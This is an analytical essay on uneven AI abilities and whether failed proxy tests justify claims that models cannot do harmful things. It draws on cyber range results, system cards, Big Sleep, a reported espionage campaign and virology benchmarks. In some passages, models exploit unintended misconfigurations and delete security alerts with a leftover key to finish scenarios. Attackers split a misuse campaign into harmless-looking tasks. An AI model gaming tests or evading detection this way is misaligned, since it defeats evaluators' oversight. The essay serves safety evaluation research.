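Language models learn first by predicting text, so they easily pick up skills that many people have written about. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, notes that the internet records what people do in the digital world and contains comparatively little about the physical one. Much physical skill isn't written down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, a technician may sense that a sample looks wrong but be unable to say why.

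Metz describes a software engineer who told several leading chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk. Written advice for a 50-metre trip is presumably nearly always to walk, and few people need to write down that a car must be at the shop to be repaired. This is only one trick question, though, and developers may well have fixed the error since.

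This cause mostly makes proxies easier than the harmful step. Written tests of biology or chemistry cover what textbooks and papers describe, but making something in a laboratory also takes hands-on skill. The studies mentioned earlier are consistent with this, since they found a gap between writing a protocol and carrying it out. An evaluator who relies on a written test should therefore expect false alarms.

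If an experienced technician does the physical work, the model only has to contribute advice, which is text. A proxy task that tests whether the model can direct a robot arm, or run the whole procedure by itself, could then be much harder than the model's share of the harmful step.

### Training on answers that a computer can check

After learning from text, models go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI who coined the term "jagged intelligence", thinks this training explains much of the unevenness in models' abilities. He argues that a model can become extremely good at a task if it can practise it, which means it must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic score for each one (quoted in Willison, 2025). In his review of 2025, he calls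 reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks the year's major new stage of training (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Mathematics meets all three requirements. Metz reports that in the summer of 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Legal argument meets them poorly. Narayanan notes that an AI cannot write millions of legal arguments and get immediate, accurate feedback on which ones were good. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, summarises a 2026 talk in which Karpathy contrasted models' skill at code and maths with their poor advice on whether to walk 50 metres to a car wash.

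METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 is unusually good at certain eight-hour optimisation tasks. The result fits this explanation, since a computer can easily measure how much faster a program runs, but doesn't prove it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, so any benefit would have had to carry over from training on similar ones. Morris and colleagues say only that this sort of training "may increase jaggedness", and don't measure whether it does.

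People disagree about how far models' skills carry over to new tasks. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". In his analogy, which Ojha recounts in *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, today's models resemble a student who has memorised every trick for programming contests, rather than one who has practised less for contests but has a real feel for the subject. This would explain how a model can score very well on coding tests and then introduce a second bug when asked to fix a simple one.

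If Sutskever is right, proxies have a general problem, because they rely on ability at one task usually coming with ability at similar tasks. Karpathy wrote in 2024 that in people, many kinds of knowledge and problem-solving ability are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. Where training has improved one skill without improving similar ones, passing or failing one task is weaker evidence about how a model will do on another.

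Training mostly makes proxy tasks easier relative to the harmful step. A proxy task is by definition safe and gradable, and tasks that are easy to grade are also easy to practise. Real operations are messier and nobody scores them automatically, so training tends to raise test scores more than real ability. As with written tests, this leads to false alarms, where a model passes the proxy but can't carry out the harmful step.

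A test task can give false reassurance if the harmful step is easier to check. Whether an attack on a piece of software worked is often obvious at once, so a model can practise that skill. If the test task is an open-ended exercise in which experts judge strategy and originality, practice has improved the model much less at what is being judged. The model could therefore do badly on the test and still be able to break into the software.

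### Tokens, images and wording

Language models also read text differently from people, in chunks called tokens, which are often whole words or large parts of words. A model that reads "strawberry" as two or three tokens doesn't see its letters directly, so it needs to have learned the spelling separately. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the way text is divided into tokens among the things that can affect a model's results without reflecting its underlying ability, along with the prompt's format, its length and restrictions on the answer. Tokens may have contributed to the Spelling Bee models missing "data", but they can't fully explain it, because the models could check a word's letters once they had thought of it.

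Researchers disagree about why language models struggle with some letter puzzles, such as "If ABC changes to ABE, what does MNO change to?" Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat the average person on puzzles like this. Lewis and Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet, and the models did worse, which they took as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar sequence, which language models do badly unless they can run code. Millière and Rathkopf, who review the dispute, add that people also have to keep count but can look back at the printed alphabet. Both sides accept that the scores fell but disagree about which ability the fall measures. A developer has the same difficulty interpreting a model's failure on a proxy task.

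The format of the answer also affects how hard a task is for a model. Hu and Frank tested whether models recognise correct grammar, using pairs like "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Asking a model which sentence was better often gave worse results than checking which one it assigned the higher probability. A model could have the grammatical knowledge and still fail the question, because the question also required it to comment on grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar result for tests of whether a model understands that someone else holds a mistaken belief.

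Mismatched instructions can have the same effect. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat models at matching subjects to verbs in sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When Lampinen gave the models a few examples, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

Pictures are a similar case. Firestone explains that human vision is sharp only at the centre of gaze, while a computer may receive the whole photograph at the same resolution, so the two do not really receive the same image. Models have done poorly on questions that rely on photographs, as the earlier comparison of Gemini models on visual puzzles showed, although the newer model did much better.

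Format problems usually make the proxy harder but not the harmful step, because an attacker can rephrase a question, describe a picture in words or give the model a program that counts letters. Format is therefore the clearest source of false reassurance among the five, and one of the easiest to find, since evaluators can present the same task in another form.

Sensitivity to wording can also make the proxy easier than the real step. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. How many does he have? The small kiwis still count, so the answer is 190. Researchers at Apple reported in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse when problems contained irrelevant details like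 this. Test designers usually remove such details, but real situations are full of them.

### Small errors over long tasks

A long job can fail because of one mistake. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from an error, it completes a 100-step job about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.366). The table shows how the completion rate changes with the reliability of each step and the number of steps.

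| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model that makes a tenth as many errors per step can do jobs ten times as long with the same success rate. Noticing and repairing nine out of ten mistakes has the same effect. People can also make mistakes at any step, but they usually notice when something has gone wrong, which is part of why they find a long routine job tedious rather than difficult.

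METR's data allow a rough check on how much accumulating errors explain. If errors were equally likely at every moment of every task, the tasks a model completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR found that they were between a sixth and a quarter as long in its 2025 paper, and roughly a tenth as long for Opus 4.6. So models fail short tasks more often than accumulating errors alone would predict. Some short tasks evidently expose a particular weakness, and that kind of failure makes a proxy misleading.

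The proxy is normally shorter than the real step, so fewer errors accumulate and the proxy is easier, as its designers intend. The exception is a long proxy that the model must finish alone, when an attacker would step in along the way. In the table's example, the model completes a 100-step test 37% of the time. If a person divides the job into ten blocks of ten steps, checks each block, and has the model retry each failed block once, the whole job succeeds 91% of the time. An evaluator who reported only the 37% would understate what the model and the attacker can do together.

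### Many attempts and a vast memory

Repetition can also work in the model's favour. A model with a 1% chance of success on each independent try has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries. Few people would try anything 300 times, so they would call such a task nearly impossible. A model may finish it in an afternoon at modest cost, provided there is a way to tell which attempt worked. Finding one faulty function among thousands is a task of this kind. A person reads slowly and gets bored, while many copies of a model can each read part of the code.

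The Dutch word puzzles give some support for this, since GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage there seemed to come from producing candidate words and judging them. Repeated attempts help less when a model's attempts at one task succeed or fail together, as they tend to in METR's data, so three hundred tries may be worth far fewer independent ones.

A proxy that allows only a few attempts gives false reassurance if the real step allows thousands. A proxy that requires one careful chain of reasoning is also weak evidence about a real step that a model can solve by searching. Allowing more attempts at the proxy doesn't fix this alone, because repeated attempts help much more on some tasks than on others. If an attacker's first mistake triggers detection, the attacker gets only one try, so a test with unlimited attempts would produce false alarms.

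Memorisation can make a test easier for a model than for a person. Mitchell points out that tests designed for people, such as the bar exam, assume that nobody taking them has memorised large parts of the internet. A person who passes the bar exam has probably also learned how to handle a case, but a model may only have read the answers. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. Tests of knowledge are therefore easy for models relative to the work they stand for, and passing them leads to false alarms about what models can do.

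Memory can also make the harmful step easier than the test task. Some projects are hard for people mainly because they require knowledge from several fields, and few people have studied them all. A model was trained on text about all of them. If the test task is a puzzle invented so that nobody could look up the answer, the test excludes an advantage that the model would have on the harmful step.

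### Are the gaps closing?

Many researchers expect the unevenness to fade. Morris and colleagues think it will probably last, but they acknowledge the opposing view that it may be "an artifact of a particular moment in time". On that view, a sufficiently advanced system could teach itself whatever it was still bad at. Moravec did not think his observation was permanent. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI improves at the pace researchers get faster hardware, and predicted that in the 2020s cheap machines would have enough power to match the brain's general intellectual performance. The economist Alex Imas told Metz that "the valleys in the technology are closing", and Metz reports that many weaknesses Karpathy and others noted in 2024 and early 2025 have gone.

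Progress on the five causes is uneven. Problems with input formats are shrinking quickly, because models read images better and can run code to count or spell. Accumulating errors are also becoming less important, as the jump in METR's time horizon between o3 and Opus 4.6 shows. The lack of physical skill is likely to last longer, although the history of computer vision is a reason not to count on that.

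Training will probably stay concentrated on checkable tasks for as long as that is the most effective way to improve a model. Morris and colleagues suggest that more or different training text might make models' abilities more even, while reinforcement learning could make them less even, and developers do both. The advantage of being able to make many attempts grows as models get faster and cheaper to run. The remaining unevenness may therefore consist less of odd failures at simple tasks and more of unusual strengths. Evaluators will find these strengths harder to notice than failures, because a skill is easy to miss if nobody tests for it.

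Sutskever calls the weakness in generalising "a very fundamental thing", and Mitchell writes that puzzling failures have persisted as systems have progressed. Both were looking at models from 2025 or earlier, but neither claim depends on one particular failure, so fixing the car question or the kiwi problem doesn't refute them. A better test would be whether models improve at tasks their developers never thought to train on.

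Even if the optimists are right, a smoother profile would do little for inability arguments. If a model's strengths and weaknesses matched those of people, human difficulty would be a good guide to the order of tasks, and failing a proxy would mean what its designers intended. But if models become smooth by catching up on their weaknesses, they will also pass most of the proxies. *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* makes a related point about people who expect AI to go on needing human partners. In chess, teams of people and computers had an edge over computers alone only for a short time. An argument that a model is safe because it still needs a competent person to fill its gaps could stop holding just as quickly.

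## Have models failed cyber tests and still done the harder thing?

Hacking is the best field to search for a documented case of a model that failed the easier test and still did the harmful step, because computers can score the exercises and people sometimes find out what a model has done to real systems. In a clean case, the same version of a model would fail a test that people find easy, then do something harder in the real world with similar tools and a similar number of attempts. The case would matter most if someone had used the failed test to argue that the model couldn't do the harmful step.

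Models have failed practice exercises that experts rated easier than others the models passed. Three real outcomes are the obvious candidates for a model failing a test and still doing the harder, harmful thing, though none is a clear example: the flaw that Google's Big Sleep agent found in 2024, the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, and the vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview found in 2026.

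### Ranking exercises by the fastest human team

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, collected 40 capture-the-flag exercises from four competitions and ranked them by first solve time, the time the fastest human team needed. These times ran from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Eight models got one attempt at each exercise. No model solved an exercise that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes, but 73% of the exercises at or below that mark were solved by at least one model. Zhang and colleagues concluded that first solve time strongly indicates how hard a task is for models.

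The test conditions may have made that cut-off sharper. The models could take only 15 actions per exercise and kept only their last three steps in memory, so they might have failed long exercises regardless of skill. First solve times are also hard to compare between competitions because the teams differ.

The ranking was less reliable below the cut-off. OpenAI's o1-preview solved four of the 40 exercises, including one with a first solve time of 11 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven, all with first solve times of 11 minutes or less. So o1-preview solved an 11-minute exercise but failed at least three that were no harder by this measure. Each model had one attempt per exercise, so some of this could be luck.

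Zhang and colleagues also split the exercises into smaller questions and let the models work through them in order. With that help, GPT-4o solved an exercise with a first solve time of 52 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given three attempts and a better terminal, solved one with a first solve time of 2 hours and 3 minutes. The human teams had no such help, so their times no longer measured the difficulty of the task the models were doing.

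*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models 70 exercises in attacking AI systems and allowed ten attempts on most of them. Leading models succeeded at tricking another model with hidden instructions 49% of the time on average, but even the best succeeded less than 26% of the time at breaking into the surrounding system. They finished in minutes what typically takes people hours or days.

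A small Llama 4 model, among the weakest tested, succeeded in 1.0% of its attempts, or about seven out of 700. It solved seven different exercises, so it must have solved each about once. Dawson and colleagues still credit it with specialised ability on certain hard exercises. A tester who gave it one attempt per exercise would probably have missed most of what it could do.

The 11-minute ceiling that Cybench found in 2024 disappeared in under two years. The AI Security Institute (AISI) rates its own hacking tasks by how long they take experts, and it timed people on over a third of them. Six of the tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed a limit on how much text it could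 process. Human time can't predict which tasks a model will fail if it passes all of them. AISI still uses human time because it thinks the alternatives are less objective, but it cautions that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and has no trouble with others that people find hard.

### A simulated attack with 32 steps

Single exercises test one skill at a time, so AISI also built ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must chain many steps together. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude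 Opus 4.6, completed 16.

The three successful attempts account for 96 of roughly 220 steps, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. This suggests that the steps were not equally hard for the model. If it had the same chance of failing at every step, it would have needed to get each step right about 96% of the time to finish three attempts in ten, and its failed attempts would have averaged about 12 steps. They averaged more, so the model probably got stuck at particular points later in the chain or ran out of its budget there, though ten attempts are too few to be sure.

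AISI's two posts give a human completion time for the whole range but not for each step, so they don't show whether an expert would also struggle at the points where Mythos Preview did.

The second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer parts of the range. AISI therefore warned against concluding from this failure that the model could not attack industrial systems.

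When a model fails an early stage of a long proxy task, evaluators can't tell whether it could have completed the later stages. An attacker who already had access to the industrial part of a network would skip the stage the model failed.

A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. A claim about what Mythos Preview could not do, based on the April version, could have been out of date within weeks, with no change in the product name to show it.

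In the April results, the model finished The Last Ones and failed Cooling Tower. The posts give no human time for Cooling Tower, so we can't tell whether this reverses the order of difficulty for humans.

The ranges are clearly easier than real attacks in one respect, because they have no active defenders and don't penalize a model for setting off alarms. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in the RAND Corporation report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, think that relevant tests will probably need defenders who can detect and counter an attack, because models have become too capable for the simpler settings. This supports the assumption in inability arguments that the test is easier than the harmful step, at least for attacks on well-defended targets, though many real targets are not well defended.

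### What OpenAI's system cards show

Since 2025, OpenAI has published results for each scenario on its own cyber range. An outside company, Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), has tested the same models on separate challenges that it grades easy, medium or hard.

The GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, shows a mismatch between what the test designers thought easy and what the model could do. OpenAI labelled some range scenarios "light" and described one of them as needing no significant reasoning or planning. The main GPT-5 model solved no range scenario unaided, with 30 tries at each light one. Yet it solved 8 of Irregular's 14 medium challenges. One of these required working out from log files how another machine behaved, then impersonating the machines it trusted. The two sets of labels come from different organisations, so the results don't establish that the order of difficulty was reversed,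 but they do show that the "light" label was a poor predictor of what the model could solve.

A smaller version of the model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, solved a light scenario twice in 30 tries. OpenAI thinks the larger model probably did worse because it typically worked for a shorter time. If so, it lacked persistence, which an attacker could partly fix by telling it to keep going.

Reversals can also happen by chance when a model gets few tries. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent failed one light scenario in all of its first 16 tries, then solved it once in 30 later tries. A model with a success rate of one in 30 would fail 16 tries in a row about 58% of the time. OpenAI's later cards, including the one with GPT-5.5 Instant's "basic" and "medium" reversal, count one success in 16 tries as a pass. Under that rule, a model with a 10% success rate on each of two equally hard scenarios would fail the first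 and pass the second about 15% of the time.

In November 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) dropped the light and medium labels and reported each scenario separately, which OpenAI said gave a clearer picture. The new model passed four scenarios that GPT-5 had failed, but GPT-5 did slightly better on Irregular's challenges. Irregular had not made full use of a feature that lets the new model keep working past its memory limit, which may explain part of the difference.

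Irregular's grades make it possible to look for reversals directly:

| Model | Easy solved | Medium solved | Hard solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 count | 17 of 18 | 8 of 14 | 0 of 4 |
| GPT-5, November 2025 count | 17 of 18 | 11 of 17 | 1 of 6 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 17 of 18 | 9 of 17 | 0 of 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | not reported | 14 of 17 | 5 of 5 |

The difficulty grades work well on average for the weaker models. But in the larger November set, GPT-5 solved a hard challenge and failed one easy and six medium ones. OpenAI reports in the model card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that it solved every hard challenge but failed three medium ones. If the proxy were a random medium challenge and the real step a random hard one, the violation rate would be 3 in 17 (18%) for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 6 in 17 (35%) for GPT-5.

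These are the clearest reversals in the cards, but they don't show that the hard challenges were easier for GPT-5.4. It left three of 22 challenges unsolved, and if those three fell at random among the 22, all of them would be medium challenges 44% of the time. For a model this strong, the grades no longer indicate where it will fail. The cards also don't explain how Irregular assigns its grades, so some medium challenges may be harder for people than their label suggests.

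### Tests that close off the easy way in

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed 12 of 15 cyber range scenarios. It passed Binary Exploitation, which was meant to be challenging. The model had to notice by itself that a server was running altered software, find a copy, analyse it and then break in. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them key information. GPT-5.3-Codex failed Leaked Token, which involves obtaining credentials and using them to move through a network. GPT-5.4 also passed Binary Exploitation and failed Leaked Token.

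This looks like an inversion, but OpenAI publishes no human times for the scenarios, and the Leaked Token results are hard to interpret. According to OpenAI, as quoted in the blog post *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max got partway through the scenario by "exploiting an unintended misconfiguration". Around the release of GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI noticed an unintended vulnerability in the scenario, which it later fixed. The table for GPT-5.3-Codex shows a pass only for GPT-5.2-Codex, but the accompanying text credits the pass to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

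Something similar happened in EDR Evasion, which temporarily locks the model out if it sets off too many alarms. GPT-5.3-Codex set off alarms, then found a leftover key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts and finished the scenario. After OpenAI removed this shortcut, the model failed. So OpenAI had already removed a shortcut from two of the three scenarios that GPT-5.3-Codex failed.

Real networks also contain leftover keys and misconfigurations, and OpenAI calls what the model did "realistic but unintended tradecraft", so the repaired scenario may be harder than some of the networks it stands for. But a real network may have people watching the alarms.

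A third scenario shows why failure alone doesn't establish which skills a model lacks. GPT-5.3-Codex was supposed to find a weakness in a server's encryption, but it read the password from system logs instead. After OpenAI fixed this, the model found the intended weakness too, so it had the skill the test was designed to measure even though it hadn't needed it at first.

Most of the evidence from these tests still supports the usual assumption that short exercises are easier than whole operations. Irregular's CyScenarioBench puts a model through attacks with several stages, in which it must choose between options and recover from its own mistakes. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex describes the model finding a cryptographic flaw in a custom protocol and recovering the protected text, yet it solved no CyScenarioBench scenario. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none, despite succeeding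 86% of the time on individual network challenges. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex found that the model consistently failed to keep its reasoning coherent across stages. GPT-5.4 solved 5 of 11 scenarios, but succeeded on only 11% of attempts on average.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that this pattern is common and concludes that tests of single tasks "underestimate operational risk". But if a model can do the single tasks and can't combine them, the tests overstate what it can do alone. They underestimate the risk only if a person can combine the tasks for it.

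### Who was claiming inability?

A reversal does damage only if someone relied on the failed test. Irregular (then Pattern Labs) made an inability argument for GPT-5, concluding from its failure on all four hard challenges that it would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Three months later, GPT-5 could solve one of the six hard challenges in a larger set. The conclusion may still have been right, since one success in six is a weak record, but its premise no longer held, even though the model was still called GPT-5.

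OpenAI's safety advisers also judged in November 2025 that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not reach the High threshold for hacking. One reason was its score on CVE-Bench, a set of known web application flaws that OpenAI uses to measure a model's consistency. OpenAI argued that even occasional mistakes would rule out attacks at scale if the mistakes formed a consistent pattern.

OpenAI later wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex had also lacked the consistency that High requires, while GPT-5.3-Codex passed all the thresholds. They scored 87% and 90% on CVE-Bench, a difference of only about three attempts out of 102 (34 challenges with three tries each). OpenAI also looked at other evidence, including the range, where the pass rate rose from 53% to 80%. Still, a model that succeeds 87% of the time is not incapable in the ordinary sense, and an attacker who can retry after a few failures would hardly notice the difference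 between 87% and 90%.

Starting with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI stopped claiming inability for its top models. It said it had no definitive proof that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous but could not rule this out, so it added safeguards. OpenAI treated GPT-5.4, which has the clearest reversal in the table above, the same way, and no safety claim depended on the medium challenges GPT-5.4 failed.

### Big Sleep, 2024

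In November 2024, Google DeepMind and Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, announced that an agent called Big Sleep had found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they learned of it, before it appeared in an official release.

Gemini 1.5 Pro had been one of the weakest models in Cybench a few months earlier. It solved 3 of the 40 exercises, none with a first solve time above 9 minutes, and did worse when Zhang and colleagues split the exercises into smaller questions. Finding a new flaw in heavily tested software sounds much harder than solving a nine-minute puzzle. Zhang and colleagues also came close to an inability claim when they explained why they released their code, writing that agents could not yet complete difficult hacking tasks, which "limits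 the risk they pose".

The two results were obtained under different conditions, however. In Cybench the model got one attempt, 15 actions and a general-purpose set-up. Google's researchers built special tools for Big Sleep, gave it recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems, which narrowed the search a great deal. Big Sleep also only had to find a flaw, while most Cybench exercises require the solver to exploit one and retrieve a flag. The two results may also come from different versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, since the name covered more than one that year.

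The statement "agents fail hard exercises" was accurate in August 2024, but soon afterwards a specialised agent did something that would be useful to an attacker. This was not a true inversion, but it is a warning about general statements based on general tests.

Better tools can also let a model pass a test it had failed, whether or not the test is easier than the harmful step. According to *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Meta reported a score of 5% on a set of hacking tests, and other researchers raised it to 100% with a better set-up. The essay adds that the model still wasn't dangerous, so Meta's conclusion was correct but its reasoning was wrong.

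### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of important decisions. The attackers had broken the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

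*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* notes that in Anthropic's published test results from that spring, Claude Opus 4 solved the one easy network challenge but only one of three medium ones, and that Anthropic still said it had ruled out dangerous hacking ability. Anthropic called a separate set of exercises "effective rule-out evaluations" and wrote that models without the relevant skills were "unlikely to either conduct autonomous operations or meaningfully assist experts". A few months later, a Claude model meaningfully assisted experts in a real operation.

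Of the three outcomes, this is where a real event came closest to contradicting a developer's reassurance, but the attack and the tests differed in important ways. The attackers chose the targets, built the system around the model and made the main decisions, while in the tests the model worked alone. The attackers also tried about 30 targets and needed only a few attempts to succeed. Anthropic's account is about Claude Code, which can run on several models, so the attack can't be matched to Opus 4's scores. And Anthropic had used its network tests as indicators of catastrophic risk, which is a higher bar than stealing data from a few organisations.

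The campaign is also an example of people dividing up a long job that a model would probably not finish alone. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released around the time of the campaign, could complete with 80% reliability hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes, under a tight limit on how much text it could process. A model like that would almost certainly fail a 20-hour range by itself, but the attackers gave it short tasks.

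In 2025, a commenter on the same essay also said that Claude Sonnet 4 could find previously unknown flaws in real software, and that disclosure was under way. The commenter's explanation was that the companies had tested poorly, not that the assumed order of difficulty was wrong. The comment gives no details that anyone could check.

### The flaws that Mythos Preview found

Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it called the model exceptionally good at finding flaws that others had overlooked. That month, the model failed Cooling Tower and did not finish The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts.

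This pair of results isn't alarming, because nobody used the ranges as a proxy for finding flaws. The ranges test whether a model can carry an attack through a network after it has got in. On the exercises closer to finding and exploiting flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Those high scores are consistent with its strong real results, as we would expect from a sound test.

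The press coverage does contain a small inability claim, though. AISI wrote that, because its ranges had no defenders, it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Help Net Security reported this as a finding that the model "can’t reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks", although AISI had not tested it on a hardened network.

### The verdicts

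| Case | Test the model failed or did badly on | Harder thing it did | True inversion? | Had anyone claimed inability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | 1 easy and 6 medium Irregular challenges | 1 hard Irregular challenge | Yes, by Irregular's grades; both are practice tasks | Yes, Irregular, from an earlier set |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, 2026 | 3 medium Irregular challenges | All 5 hard ones | Yes, by Irregular's grades; both are practice tasks | No |
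| GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Leaked Token | Binary Exploitation | Unclear: no human times, and OpenAI had altered the failed scenario | No |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Cooling Tower | The Last Ones | Unclear: no human time for Cooling Tower | No |
| Big Sleep, 2024 | 37 of 40 Cybench exercises | Found a new flaw in SQLite | No: different tools, starting point and task | Partly, by Zhang and colleagues, about agents in general |
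| Espionage campaign, 2025 | 2 of 3 medium network challenges (Opus 4) | Did most of the work in real intrusions | No: human help, many targets, model version unclear | Yes, Anthropic, about catastrophic risk |
| Mythos Preview's discoveries, 2026 | Cooling Tower, and 7 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones | Found overlooked flaws in real software | No: different skills, and strong scores on the closer tests | No, except in press coverage |

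None of the real-world outcomes in the table clearly shows a model failing a proxy test and then succeeding at the real step. This supports the assumption that the test is easier less than it may seem to, because a real attacker will hardly ever use the same version, tools and number of attempts as the evaluators. Almost any real case will therefore differ from the test in ways that make the two hard to compare. Those differences can explain why the test misled, but they don't make the inability argument sound, because it was supposed to cover attackers who bring their own tools and skills.

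There have also been few chances for a clean case to appear. It requires a model weak enough to fail the proxy test but strong enough to do real damage, and a developer willing to call the model safe because it failed. For OpenAI's top models, this combination stopped being possible in February 2026, when the company stopped ruling out dangerous hacking ability.

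## What do the biology and AI-research tests show?

In hacking, an inability argument could go wrong because a model might fail an easy exercise and then do something harder. The evidence from biology and AI research mostly shows the reverse, with models doing better on tests than on work closer to the harmful step. Models beat nearly all experts on a difficult written virology test, but in the one large laboratory trial they gave beginners little measurable help. They can make AI training code run dozens of times faster, yet Anthropic, which tracks its own pace of research, has found no sustained doubling of that pace that it can attribute to AI. These results support the assumption that a test is easier than the harmful step. They also show that experts misjudge how much easier it is, and sometimes which of two tasks is harder.

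### An exam that most virologists fail

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well a person or model can troubleshoot a virology experiment. Cai (2025) explained in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about the biosecurity group SecureBio's work, that the solver reads about a laboratory problem and decides which factors to change. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, add that many questions include images and rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up in practice and seldom write down. The designers tried to leave out anything a solver could find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

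Models quickly passed that level. According to Cai, OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the median virologist. A member of the team behind the laboratory trial recalls in a post for METR (2026) that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists in their own specialities. Claude Mythos 5.1 has since scored 58%.

All-or-nothing marking exaggerates these gaps. In each question, the solver sees 4 to 10 statements and must pick out exactly the true ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). If a virologist judges each statement correctly 78% of the time, and the judgements are independent, the virologist will get a six-statement question right only 22% of the time. A solver who is right about each statement 91% of the time will get 57%. So a model that scores well over twice as high as the experts may be only modestly better at judging each claim.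 A blind guesser would get at most about 6%, and the study's novices with only internet access got 5.1%.

Reflection AI tested a text-only model and reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that such a model has to skip 172 of the 279 VCT questions because they include images. If a developer counted the skipped questions as failures, the model would seem to know far less virology than it does.

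### LAB-Bench, and which tests bear on real risk

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is a much broader set of multiple-choice questions about biology research. Its parts cover recalling the scientific literature, reading figures and tables, searching databases, correcting protocols (the written recipes for experiments), working with DNA sequences and planning how to join pieces of DNA. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on safety tests of a programming model, describes two of these parts. For the protocol part, the question writers changed or removed a step in published protocols. The solver learns what went wrong with the result and must work out which step to fix. The sequence part covers 15 routine molecular biology tasks, and the testers ran it with and without software for handling DNA.

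Ho and Berg examined the tests that AI companies used to judge biological risk in mid-2025. Automatically marked question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most common were VCT, parts of LAB-Bench, and WMDP, whose questions about hazardous knowledge often read like a science quiz. Ho and Berg think VCT is much more informative about real risk than the other two. It covers practical know-how that would matter for making an animal virus, while LAB-Bench draws on published information about biology in general.

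They are particularly sceptical of the protocol questions. Nobody knows how well the planted errors resemble the mistakes people make in laboratories, and an attacker could download the correct protocol. So spotting planted errors isn't a necessary part of the harmful step, and a model that is bad at it could still help someone who already has the correct protocol.

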